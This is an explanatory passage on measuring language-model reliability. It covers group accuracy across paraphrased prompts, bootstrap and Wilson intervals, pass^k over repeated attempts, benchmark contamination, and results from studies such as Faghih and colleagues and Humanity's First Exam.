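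### Intervals that keep groups whole

Each group contributes one pass or fail to group accuracy, so the sample size is the number of groups. ChatGPT's score of 39.7% on 209 sentence puzzles has a 95% margin of error of about 6.6 points. Using the 627 individual prompts as the sample size would give a margin of 3.8 points, which is too small.

The same mistake affects the margin of error for per-prompt accuracy, because answers to variants of one task aren't independent. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction from survey sampling. The variance increases by a factor of

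1 + ρ(k − 1)

With four variants and ρ = 0.5, the variance is 2.5 times as large and the standard error is about 1.6 times as large.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Accounting for the groups made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between translations. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error became 3.05 times as large. The effect was smaller in *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compares research proposals in sets of six related pairs. Keeping the sets whole widened its intervals by 11% to 27%.

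One method that works for all these measures is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results:

1. Draw as many groups as the benchmark has, at random and with replacement, keeping every variant and result in each group together.
2. Calculate per-prompt accuracy, group accuracy, the independence baseline and the differences between them.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the values for each measure.

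*Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) uses this method for items that each appear in 27 combinations of languages, and the software library *evalci* (2026) has a function for it. Drawing single prompts instead would break up the groups, because a sample might include one wording of a task twice and omit another, leaving no complete group to score. To compare two models, researchers should use the same draw of groups for both, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models and the shared difficulty then cancels out.

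With few groups, the bootstrap and the usual normal approximation both give intervals that are too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues found that with 100 independent questions, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model passes every group, both methods give an interval of zero width, as if its score were certain. For a single group accuracy, the Wilson interval avoids both problems, and most statistical software includes it. A model that passes all 20 groups has a 95% Wilson interval from about 84% to 100%.

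## What rewording alone does to model scores

Most of the benchmarks in the previous section changed more than the wording within a group. Faghih and colleagues changed only the wording, testing 13 models on paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. SimpleQA tests factual knowledge, TruthfulQA tests factual knowledge about common misconceptions, and GSM8K and the harder MATH-500 test maths. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, and an average of 8.44 per GSM8K question passed the automatic checks. Random sampling was off, so differences between a model's answers to the same question should come mainly from the wording.

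The table gives the results for GPT-4.1, the strongest of the 13 on factual questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Original wording | Average over paraphrases | Majority vote | Any-variant accuracy | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 970 | 94.0% | 89.7% | 93.6% | 96.5% | 70.0% |
| MATH-500 | 143 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 90.9% | 96.5% | 84.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 405 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 75.1% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
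| SimpleQA | 1,040 | 38.3% | 37.4% | 38.4% | 49.2% | 25.0% |

Average accuracy on the paraphrases is 1 to 4 points below accuracy on the original wording, but group accuracy is 10 to 24 points below it. Group sizes may differ between benchmarks, so the last column can't show which benchmark is most sensitive to wording.

Another table in the study puts GPT-4.1's group accuracy on GSM8K at 87.2%, but only 70.0% fits the other results. GPT-4.1 answered at least one paraphrase correctly for 936 of the 970 questions, and the detailed disagreement rates imply mixed results on 257 of those. That leaves 679 questions, or 70.0%, with every paraphrase answered correctly. The study's summary table gives mixed results for 15% of questions, the figure quoted in the section on grading. That 15% fits neither 87.2% nor 70.0%. For MATH-500, the two tables give 84.6% and 88.1%, and the other results don't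 show as clearly which is correct.

The same counts are consistent only if the groups exclude the original wording. Including it would make little difference. GPT-4.1 got only seven GSM8K questions wrong in the original wording and right in every paraphrase, so its group accuracy would fall to 69.3%.

GPT-4.1 passed 70% of the GSM8K groups. It would have passed only about 40% if its failures on different paraphrases were unrelated. The difference reflects a correlation of roughly 0.5 between its results on two paraphrases of the same question, so its errors are concentrated on certain questions, though not enough to keep group accuracy close to its average accuracy.

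Rewording makes some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. GPT-4.1 answered 398 SimpleQA questions correctly in their original wording. By majority vote over the paraphrases, it lost 45 of these and gained 46 others, so its total rose by one. On GSM8K it lost 17 of its 912 right answers (1.9%) and corrected 13 of its 58 wrong ones (22.4%). The second rate is higher only because there were so few wrong answers to begin with.

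Faghih and colleagues also stress cases in which accuracy doesn't change. Qwen3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both in the original wording and by majority vote, yet its grade changed on 89 questions (23%). The model lost 22 right answers and gained 22, and the other 45 changes were between a wrong answer and no attempt.

### Larger models and models that reason

The study includes six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, each tested with and without a reasoning mode in which the model works through a problem at length before answering. The table shows their group accuracy.

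| Qwen3 size | GSM8K | GSM8K, reasoning | MATH-500 | MATH-500, reasoning | TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 22.2% | 45.9% | 38.0% | 75.2% | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| 1.7B | 47.1% | 58.2% | 52.6% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 34.1% |
| 4B | 59.6% | 72.6% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 16.9% | 48.3% |
| 8B | 62.3% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 94.2% | 31.9% | 61.5% |
| 14B | 68.1% | 74.2% | 81.8% | 93.4% | 41.2% | 64.8% |
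| 32B | 67.9% | 71.1% | 76.7% | 93.6% | 44.1% | 69.8% |

Size and reasoning both raise group accuracy, but they also raise average accuracy, which would raise group accuracy anyway. Comparing models with similar average accuracy separates the two effects. On GSM8K, the 1.7B model with reasoning and the 4B model without it both average about 85.5% over the paraphrases, and they pass 58.2% and 59.6% of the groups. On MATH-500, the 0.6B model with reasoning and the 4B model without it both average about 87%, and they pass 75.2% and 73.7%. On TruthfulQA, the 1.7B model with reasoning averages 52.0% and passes 34.1%, and the 8B model without it averages 49.9% and passes 31.9%. In these comparisons, reasoning raises group accuracy about as much as the gain in average accuracy would predict.

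The comparison on TruthfulQA is the least certain, because the scores with reasoning cover only 226 to 293 of the 511 questions. The study accepted a grade only if at least three of four judge models agreed, which probably explains the missing questions. The scored questions may be easier to grade and to answer.

Reasoning can't supply a fact the model doesn't know. On SimpleQA, no Qwen3 model passed more than 1.6% of the groups, with or without reasoning. For four of the six model sizes, the grade changed between the original wording and the majority vote more often with reasoning than without it.

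Lunardi and colleagues got a less favourable result when they asked older models to reason step by step and took a vote over five attempts. Accuracy typically rose by less than 3%, while the consistency of answers across paraphrases fell by about 7%.

The gap between any-variant and group accuracy is widest for models of middling ability. On TruthfulQA it is 46 points for Qwen3 4B, which averages 38.6%, and still 27 points for GPT-4.1. The gap is narrower for a strong model partly because high average accuracy leaves less room for one. *Hallucination-R1*, whose paraphrase writer was trained to find failures, also reports that stronger models make fewer errors on a single paraphrase but still often fail at least one of five.

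These 13 models, which include GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 from 2025, are not among the newest. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested two somewhat later models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on six multiple-choice benchmarks, comparing accuracy on the original questions with accuracy on the worst of three kinds of paraphrase. Claude lost 0.4 points and GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7. Six open-weight models lost 1.2 points or less. Romanou and colleagues caution that paraphrases written by a language model may be easier to understand because they standardise the language. These are changes in average accuracy, so they don't show how many individual questions each model gained and lost.

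### How much of the GSM8K loss comes from faulty paraphrases?

On GSM8K, the three newer GPT models and the Qwen3 models from 4B upwards lost between 4.3 and 6.3 points of average accuracy when the questions were paraphrased. When scored by majority vote across the paraphrases, they lost between 0.1 and 1.9 points. Defective paraphrases could produce this pattern, because every model would lose credit on the same few prompts, and the answers to the sound paraphrases of each question would outvote the answer to the faulty one. Real sensitivity to wording could also produce it if most questions had one or two difficult paraphrases.

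The human check leaves room for many defects. Annotators' judgments matched those of the automatic checks for 92.4% of 380 GSM8K pairs. If each disagreement were a defective paraphrase, and defects fell independently, the formula from the section on writing variants gives

1 − 0.924^8.44 ≈ 49%

so about half the groups would contain at least one. The share that spoils a group must be smaller than that. Qwen3 14B with reasoning passed 74.2% of its groups, so at most about a quarter can contain a paraphrase that makes the expected answer unobtainable. Some disagreements probably concern shades of meaning that don't affect the answer, and defects may cluster on the same questions. But a defect rate of just under 4%, half the rate of disagreement, would be enough to produce all of GPT-4.1's mixed results.

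The MATH-500 results are another reason to suspect that some GSM8K rewordings changed the problem. With reasoning, the Qwen3 models from 4B upwards pass 93% to 94% of the groups on MATH-500 but only 71% to 74% on GSM8K, although the MATH-500 problems are harder. A model that can solve competition problems in about eight wordings should not often fail reworded word problems about shopping. GSM8K problems are mostly prose, which gives a paraphraser more chances to alter a condition. However, the MATH-500 groups may be smaller, which would make them easier to pass, and the results cover only about 140 problems.

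Faghih and colleagues respond by applying a stricter filter, which requires a second model to agree that each paraphrase keeps the original meaning. This raised human agreement to about 97.7%. The average group shrank to 7.30 paraphrases with GPT-5 as the second judge and to 4.37 with GPT-5.4 mini. They report that the overall pattern persisted and conclude that loose filtering doesn't explain it. Their table gives the share of questions on which the majority vote differed from the original result.

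| Model | Original filter | GPT-5.4 mini added | GPT-5 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.7% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o | 2.9% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.7% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 17.7% | 19.2% | 18.8% |

The stricter filters change little for the two weak models in the table, but adding GPT-5 removes 28% to 49% of the mismatches for the three GPT models, so faulty paraphrases probably caused a good part of their apparent instability. The majority vote is also a lenient test, because a single defect seldom changes it.

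Group accuracy is far more sensitive to defects. Faghih and colleagues plot it under each filter but don't give the values. They say the gap between any-variant and group accuracy remains substantial. Filtering also makes the groups smaller, which alone would narrow the gap somewhat. If the remaining 2.3% of disagreements were all independent defects, they would affect about 16% of groups with 7.3 paraphrases.

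The true figure for GPT-4.1 on faithful paraphrases of GSM8K is therefore probably above 70%, possibly well above. Researchers could test this directly by checking whether different models fail the same paraphrases, then having people read those shared failures.

The results on factual questions are more secure. Human agreement was 98.0% on TruthfulQA and 96.9% on SimpleQA. Suppose those groups also have eight paraphrases, and every disagreement is an independent defect that makes the model fail the group. Defects would then explain about 13 points of the 27-point gap between GPT-4.1's any-variant and group accuracy on TruthfulQA, and about 11 points of the 24-point gap on SimpleQA, leaving more than half of each gap unexplained.

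### Do models keep their rank?

Lunardi and colleagues tested more models on far more questions, but measured average accuracy and agreement rather than group accuracy. They gave 34 models the original and five machine-written paraphrases of each question from six multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, MMLU, OpenBookQA, RACE and SciQ. The answer options and their order stayed the same. On average, a model chose the same option for all six wordings of 70% to 85% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

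To see how rewording affects a total score, the researchers built 1,000 versions of each benchmark, picking one of the six wordings at random for every question. Most models scored lower on these versions than on the original. On MMLU, the original score was above the middle half of the reworded scores for 28 models, within it for five and below it for one. This count doesn't show how much accuracy the models lost, because a total over roughly 14,000 questions varies so little between random versions that a loss of a few tenths of a point could put the original score above the middle half.

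The order of the models hardly changed. Lunardi and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of models that keep their order minus the share that swap. It was above 0.9 on every benchmark. The 34 models form 561 pairs, so a tau of 0.9 means that about 28 pairs swapped.

Rankings easily stay stable when models' scores are far apart, and these models ranged from 24% to 87% in average accuracy. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector tasks, found a tau of only 0.68 between prompt variants for the overall scores of 15 models. Individual models moved by up to seven places, mostly in the crowded middle of the ranking, where a score change of 0.01 or 0.02 moves a model several places. In *Brittlebench*, a single change to the prompt altered the ranking in 63% of cases. Its changes include typing errors and stray characters as well as paraphrases. It also counts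 one swap between two close models as a new ranking, so a tau of 0.9 among 34 models would count as an altered ranking too.

Models also tend to rank in much the same order on group accuracy as on ordinary accuracy. Among the 13 main models that Faghih and colleagues tested on TruthfulQA, only one of the 78 pairs changes order. GPT-3.5 scores higher than Qwen3 8B on the original wording (52.3% to 47.4%) but lower on group accuracy (29.8% to 31.9%).

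On SimpleQA, group accuracy reversed the order of two models. GPT-4o answered 19.8% of the questions correctly in their original wording, compared with 15.7% for GPT-4.1 mini, but GPT-4.1 mini passed 8.4% of the groups and GPT-4o only 7.6%. GPT-4o declined to answer 56% of the original questions and 64% of the paraphrases, compared with about 5% for GPT-4.1 mini. Some of GPT-4o's failed groups may therefore contain refusals rather than wrong answers. A user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one might still prefer GPT-4o.

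Lunardi and colleagues also compared models' accuracy with their consistency, meaning how often they chose the same option in all six wordings. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones tended to be more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, so the less accurate ones tended to give the same answer more often. The researchers suggest that such models are too simple to react to differences in wording, but say this doesn't explain why the most consistent models are also the most often wrong.

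The paper's accuracy table suggests a simpler reason. Six of the small models, from different developers, have almost identical scores on every benchmark, including 25% on HellaSwag and 27% on OpenBookQA. Scores this close are unlikely unless each model always picks the same option number. A model that always answers "1" is perfectly consistent and right about a quarter of the time. These six models would lower the correlation whatever the relationship among the others.

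### What one right answer shows

GPT-4.1 failed 642 SimpleQA questions in their original wording, but for 131 of them it answered at least one paraphrase correctly. Faghih and colleagues see such cases as strong evidence that the model has the knowledge but fails to retrieve it reliably. They argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely when the model writes its own answer. For example, a model that knew only that the capital of France is a city would have thousands of cities to guess from.

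This argument is weaker when the model has already narrowed the field. Suppose it considers three people equally likely to have won a prize, and small differences in wording decide which name it gives. Each paraphrase has a one in three chance of producing the right name, so with eight paraphrases the chance of at least one success is

1 − (2/3)^8 ≈ 96%

Any-variant accuracy would count the model as knowing the winner, even though it can't tell the winner from the other two. Turning off random sampling doesn't prevent this, because rewording the question can still change which answer the model guesses. On multi-step maths problems, a correct answer is less likely to be luck, since a model that misunderstands a problem will seldom reach the right number by accident.

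How often the model answers a question correctly across paraphrases is better evidence that it knows the answer than a single correct answer is. GPT-4.1 was right by majority vote on 46 of the 131 SimpleQA questions, and unlucky wording plausibly explains why it missed the original versions of those. For the other 85, only a minority of paraphrases produced the right answer, which guessing among a few candidates would explain equally well.

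*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* also treats success in at least one wording as a sign of knowledge, but it lets wrong answers benefit from rewording too. Its method, ParaEval, scores each answer option, right or wrong, by whichever of several wordings the model assigns the highest probability, then compares the options.

To test ParaEval, the researchers trained English and Spanish models on the same documents, translated for the Spanish model, so that both should have learned the same facts. With 1 billion parameters, the English model scored 71.6% on the ARC-Easy science questions under ordinary scoring, and the Spanish model scored 66.3%. When the models had to write out their answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%, which suggests that much of the gap under ordinary scoring came from the wording of the options. ParaEval reduced such gaps to less than 1 point.

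A further experiment shows why wrong answers need the same treatment. The smallest English model's accuracy rose by about 8 points when only the correct option could use its best wording, and fell by about 12 when only the wrong options could. Any-variant accuracy resembles the first condition because it counts the right answer if it ever appears and ignores how often any particular wrong answer appears. Comparing how many paraphrases produce each answer would be fairer.

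Failing every rewording of a question also doesn't prove that a model lacks knowledge of the answer. *Inside-Out* (2025) measures a model's knowledge of a fact by how often correct answers rank above incorrect ones. It compares rankings based on the model's internal computations with rankings based on its outputs, such as the probability it assigns to each answer. In some cases the internal ranking was perfect, but the model almost never produced the correct answer, even over a very large number of attempts. In such a case, the model could get every paraphrase of the question wrong. Any-variant accuracy is therefore not a true upper limit on a model's knowledge, and it can be too low for some questions and too high for others.

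Knowledge that doesn't show up in a model's answers has no value to a user, and group accuracy can be measured without settling what the model knows. It misleads only when someone takes a failed group as evidence of missing knowledge. GPT-4.1 failed 291 of the 970 GSM8K groups, but it got every paraphrase wrong in only 34 of those.

### Do the losses come from memorised questions?

Benchmark questions are often public, so a model may have been trained on them. A model that had memorised an answer along with the exact wording of its question would do better on the original than on paraphrases. Researchers therefore sometimes treat a lower score on paraphrases as a sign of contamination, meaning that test questions were in the training data.

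Faghih and colleagues object that rewording changes answers in both directions. Memorised wording can explain why a model loses a right answer but not why it gains one, so at least some of the instability must have another cause. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 lost 45 right answers and gained 46, so the original wording gave it no net advantage. This doesn't rule out memorisation of some questions, because gains elsewhere could hide the losses it causes. The net loss is the more relevant figure for memorisation. It is largest on GSM8K, but defective paraphrases could also explain it there.

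The best evidence that models memorise the wording of benchmark questions comes from comparing old and new benchmarks. *SPENCE* (Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on turning questions into database queries. GPT-5 wrote ten paraphrases of each question, and the researchers ranked them by how much their sentence structure differed from the original. On Spider (2018), all six models lost more than 10 points on the most distant paraphrases. On SParC and CoSQL (both 2019), accuracy held steady or rose slightly for the closest paraphrases, then declined for more distant ones. On BIRD (2023), accuracy hardly changed at any distance.

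Memorisation would produce this order, because older benchmarks have had more time to appear in training data. But the four benchmarks also differ in ways other than age. For instance, a rewording may replace words that match database column names, which would lower scores more on a benchmark whose original questions follow those names closely.

Faulty paraphrases could also explain the losses here. In a check of 100 Spider examples, people judged just over 85% of the paraphrases equivalent to the original. Safarzadeh and colleagues found no systematic difference in equivalence between close and distant paraphrases, which would mean that faulty paraphrases can't explain the growing losses. But with only 100 examples and three distances, the check could easily have missed a 15-point difference.

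Lunardi and colleagues looked for the same trend across their six benchmarks. More models did better with the original wording on older benchmarks, but the correlation with release date was −0.33 and not statistically significant. They conjecture that memorisation is the cause.

A smaller test shows how such results can mislead. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) gave six models 100 MMLU questions and paraphrases of them. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4%, which they attribute to familiarity with the published wording. Four models lost between 6 and 14 points, but GPT-4o gained 8.9, possibly because it had written the paraphrases. DeepSeek-R1 also gained, but it scored only 29% on the original questions, about what guessing would give, so its answers may not have been read correctly. With 100 questions, a change of several points in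 one model's score could also be due to chance.

A model that does equally well on paraphrases may still have seen the questions. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs of contamination inside a model, cites earlier work in which training on paraphrased test questions raised benchmark scores and searches for matching text didn't detect it. A model trained on several versions of each question could therefore reach high group accuracy on a public benchmark from memory. Only new questions can show whether it would do as well on a task it hasn't seen.

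## Testing different wordings and repeated attempts together

Most of the tests in the previous section gave a model each wording only once. But a model normally samples its reply, choosing each next piece of text at random from the likely candidates, so it may fail a second wording by chance. To find out whether the wording made the difference, researchers have to repeat prompts as well as reword them.

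### When all k attempts must be right

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, on serving customers of a simulated shop and a simulated airline. An attempt succeeded only if it left the company's database in the right state and gave the customer the necessary information. The paper introduced pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. An older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several solutions and keep one that works. Yao and colleagues used pass^k because a company answering customers can't do that.

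If a model makes n attempts at a task and gets c of them right, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark's score is the average over tasks. This is the formula for Shah and colleagues' consensus score, with attempts in place of wordings. For five right answers in six attempts, pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but that shortcut overestimates pass^k on average when n is small.

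The estimate assumes that the attempts are interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this holds only if earlier attempts don't affect later ones. For example, if an agent cancels an order, the tester must restore it before the next attempt.

On the shop tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when attempts share a hidden condition, pass^k can't be lower than the single-attempt success rate raised to the power k, and recommends investigating large gaps between the two. Task difficulty is such a condition here, and differences between tasks raise pass^k for the same reason that they raise group accuracy above p^k.

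In these tests, though, the wording also changed between attempts, because a second language model played the customer from a written brief and phrased the request differently each time. Yao and colleagues regard this as a strength, because real customers vary their wording too. But their pass^k combines the effects of sensitivity to wording and the agent's own randomness, so a low score could come from either.

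### How much changes when the wording doesn't

In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked models each question ten times with the same prompt. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge benchmark, and MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions. The researchers called an answer consistent if the model chose the same option at least nine times out of ten. They repeated the test at three settings of temperature, which controls how random the sampling is.

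The table shows some of their results on MMLU-Redux. The last column is the share of all questions for which the answer was both consistent and right.

| Model | Temperature | Average accuracy | Consistent | Consistent and right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 59.0% | 53% | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.0 | 42.8% | 11% | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 64.5% | 79% | 58% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 61.6% | 50% | 43% |
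| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 80.5% | 98% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 80.5% | 94% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 0.3 | 82.6% | 96% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 1.0 | 82.3% | 87% | 77% |

At a temperature of 0.3, Llama 3 8B's total score varied little between runs (standard deviation 0.4 points), but the model gave a consistent answer to only about half the questions. Gains on some questions cancel losses on others between runs, just as they do between wordings. At a temperature of 1.0, the model reliably answered a tenth of the questions correctly, so it would fail most groups even if every variant had the same wording.

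The two larger models were much steadier. Pinhanez and colleagues tested only three models of that size and warn that these models may have memorised some of the questions. Consistency is also a poor guide to accuracy on hard material. On MedQA, the medical model BioMistral-7B answered 75% of questions consistently at a temperature of 0.3, but only about a third of those answers were right.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, used more attempts and a temperature of 0, which in theory makes a model give the same output every time it receives the same prompt. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 100 times with each of four prompts, and counted how many questions each model got right in at least 51, at least 90, or all 100 attempts. The approximate GPT-4o results below are calculated from the reported differences between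 each score and 25%.

| Prompt | At least 51 right | At least 90 right | All 100 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a set answer format | 47% | 36% | 30% |
| Without the answer format | 46% | 30% | 22% |
| "Please answer the following question" | 45% | 31% | 24% |
| "I order you to answer the following question" | 49% | 33% | 22% |

With the standard prompt, GPT-4o answered about one question in six correctly on most attempts but not all. Faghih and colleagues turned off random sampling for their paraphrase tests, but ordinary variation between attempts may still explain some of their mixed results. That variation was probably smaller on their school maths problems than on graduate-level science questions.

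Meincke and colleagues stress that when all 100 answers had to be right, neither model did significantly better than random guessing, which they put at 25%. That comparison is too harsh, because a model that guessed at random would reach 25% only if it repeated its first guess all 100 times.

Without the answer format, GPT-4o scored 8.6 points lower at the strictest threshold but only 1.5 points lower at the loosest. The model may have answered less consistently, or the grader may occasionally have failed to find the answer in a free-form reply. Either would prevent a perfect record while leaving most answers marked correct.

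### Several attempts at every variant

Suppose two models, C and D, each make six attempts at four wordings of one task. The table shows how many attempts are right.

| | W1 | W2 | W3 | W4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 20 of 24 |
| Model D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 of 24 |

A tester who tried each wording once could easily see three right answers and one wrong one from either model. With six attempts at each wording, the tester can see that Model C has trouble with W4, while Model D occasionally gives a wrong answer to any wording. Asking five times and taking the most common answer would nearly always get the right answer from Model D, but Model C would usually still fail W4.

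If we treat these counts as exact success rates, we can split the variance of a single result into a part due to repetition and a part due to wording. The repetition part is the average of p(1 − p) over the wordings, where p is the success rate for each wording. For C, this is 0.056 of a total of 0.139, so 40% of the variance comes from repetition and 60% from wording. For D, all of it comes from repetition. We can't separate the two parts with only one attempt per wording. Srikanth and colleagues attribute all the variance within a task to paraphrasing, so their method works only if the model's replies don't vary between attempts.

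A simpler check compares pass^4 for a single wording, averaged over the wordings, with group accuracy from one attempt at each of four wordings. Both scores require four right answers. If wording has no effect, they're equal, as they are for Model D at 48%. Otherwise group accuracy is lower, because the product of four success rates can't exceed the average of their fourth powers. Model C scores 75% on pass^4 and 33% on group accuracy.

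The number of attempts limits how precisely we can estimate a model's failure rate on any one prompt. A model that answers correctly six times out of six could still have a failure rate as high as 39%, at the 95% confidence level. If it answers correctly 100 times out of 100, that upper limit falls to 3%.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares two settings by marking each task as solved every time or not, then using McNemar's test to check whether more tasks changed in one direction than the other. The test would show no difference if gains and losses were equal, even if many tasks changed, so the changed tasks should also be counted.

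Meincke and colleagues made 100 attempts per prompt, which let them measure the effect of wording on individual questions. GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often on one question when told "Please answer" instead of "I order you to answer", and 63 points less often on another. Chance can't explain gaps that large, and seventeen of the twenty biggest differences they list would remain significant after a strict correction for comparing 198 questions. Yet the two prompts' overall scores didn't differ significantly. For GPT-4o on this benchmark, a small change of wording altered the success rate on particular questions, and the answers also varied between repeats of the same prompt.

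### How Humanity's First Exam chose its groups

The largest test of current models with this design is *Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues released in November 2026. It has 136 groups of four prompts, and the researchers ran 18 models six times on each prompt, for a total of 58,752 attempts.

The tasks are meant to be ones that people find easy. The researchers began with social media posts about elementary mistakes by language models, which they used to define 23 basic skills, such as counting objects, sorting a list or reading text in an image. They then wrote new prompts and selected them in several steps:

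1. **Original prompts.** Each had to make at least one of five models fail at least once in four attempts. It also had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. This left 321 prompts.
2. **Variants.** Writers made four variants of each original by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing the image. They kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it at least once. They dropped six originals for which they couldn't find four such variants, leaving 315 groups of five.
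3. **Human check.** Four people attempted each original, without tools. The researchers removed the 64 groups whose original fewer than three people solved.
4. **Audit.** They removed another 115 groups because the original or at least two variants were ambiguous, had a wrong reference answer, caused trouble for the grader or changed the task too much.
5. **Equal sizes.** They dropped one variant from each remaining group. This was a variant that the audit had flagged, if there was one, and otherwise a redundant variant that models passed most often.

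The audit removed 46% of the groups that had passed the human check. If those groups had stayed in, much of the measured unreliability could have come from flaws in the benchmark.

The people who attempted the original prompts were right 80.3% of the time before the researchers removed any groups, and 90.8% of the time on the 136 originals that remained. A reviewer attributed all the remaining errors to the people, not the prompts. The 90.8% figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose prompts that most of these same people had solved. Nobody tested people on the variants, so there is no human group score. If human errors were unrelated across four prompts, a person with 90.8% accuracy would pass 68% of groups with one attempt at each prompt.

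### Sixteen right answers, or four

For a prompt with c right answers in six attempts, Kelly and colleagues estimate pass^k with the formula from *τ-bench*. They then multiply the results for the four prompts in a group:

family pass^1 = ∏ cⱼ/6

family pass^4 = ∏ C(cⱼ, 4)/15, multiplied over j = 1, …, 4

Family pass^1, the equivalent of group accuracy, is the chance of passing the group with one attempt at each prompt. Family pass^4, the main reliability score, is much stricter because it requires four right answers at each prompt, or sixteen in all. If a model gets 23 of its 24 attempts at a group right, the group's family pass^1 is 83% but its family pass^4 is 33%.

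Kelly and colleagues define family pass^1 but publish no values for it. Their other results do limit what it can be. It can't be lower than family pass^4, or lower than 1 − 4 × (1 − pass@1), the usual minimum for groups of four, where pass@1 is per-prompt accuracy. There is also an upper limit. Requiring one right answer at a prompt instead of four raises that prompt's factor by the difference between its pass@1 and its pass^4, and the other three factors can't exceed 1. Therefore

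family pass^1 ≤ family pass^4 + 4 × (pass@1 − pass^4)

The last column below gives the resulting range for some of the 18 models.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 | Possible family pass^1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 92–94% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 89–93% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 87–91% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 82–88% |
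| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 74–81% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 65–77% |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4 of the 18 models, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 18.6%. Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on single attempts and by 29.4 points on family pass^4. Astra's lead on group accuracy must be between 16 and 29 points. Because there are only 136 groups, the 95% margin of error on family pass^4 is about 4 points for Astra and 8 for Opus.

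At the other extreme, all the top twelve models scored at least 99.3% on family pass@4, which requires only one of the sixteen answers to be right. Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of the underlying ability. But a model can score 100% for a group on this measure while failing one of its four prompts every time. That prompt may require something the model can't do, such as seeing a half-hidden object in one particular image.

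### Failures that recur and failures that don't

On average, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed in all six attempts, and the other half came from prompts with mixed results. The split varied between models. GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.9% chance of answering a prompt correctly at least once in four attempts and a 97.5% chance of answering it correctly all four times, so it got almost every prompt either right every time or wrong every time.

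This even split does not mean that wording and chance contributed equally. Model C got two of six attempts right on W4, which counts as a mixed result, although that wording was clearly harder for it than the others. The split also depends on requiring four right answers per prompt, which penalises occasional slips heavily.

Kelly and colleagues report that the correlation within groups is only 0.09 to 0.20 for the top twelve models, so failing one prompt is a weak sign that a model will fail the others in its group. Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 of 80.5% is only slightly above the 77.4% expected if failures on the four prompts were unrelated.

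Repeated attempts at the same prompt are far more closely related. If sₘ is the probability that m attempts at a prompt all fail, then

pass^4 = 1 − 4s₁ + 6s₂ − 4s₃ + s₄

For Gemini 4 Carbon, s₁ is 4.4% and s₄ is 3.0%. Since s₃ can't be smaller than s₄, the equation gives an s₂ of at least 3.4%, so the correlation between two attempts is at least about 0.75. The same calculation gives a correlation of about two thirds or more for each of the top twelve models. So for these models, no more than about a third of the variance in single results comes from differences between repeated attempts. If the reported correlations refer to single attempts, another 9% to 20% comes from differences between groups. The rest, around half or more, depends on which of the group's four prompts the model received.

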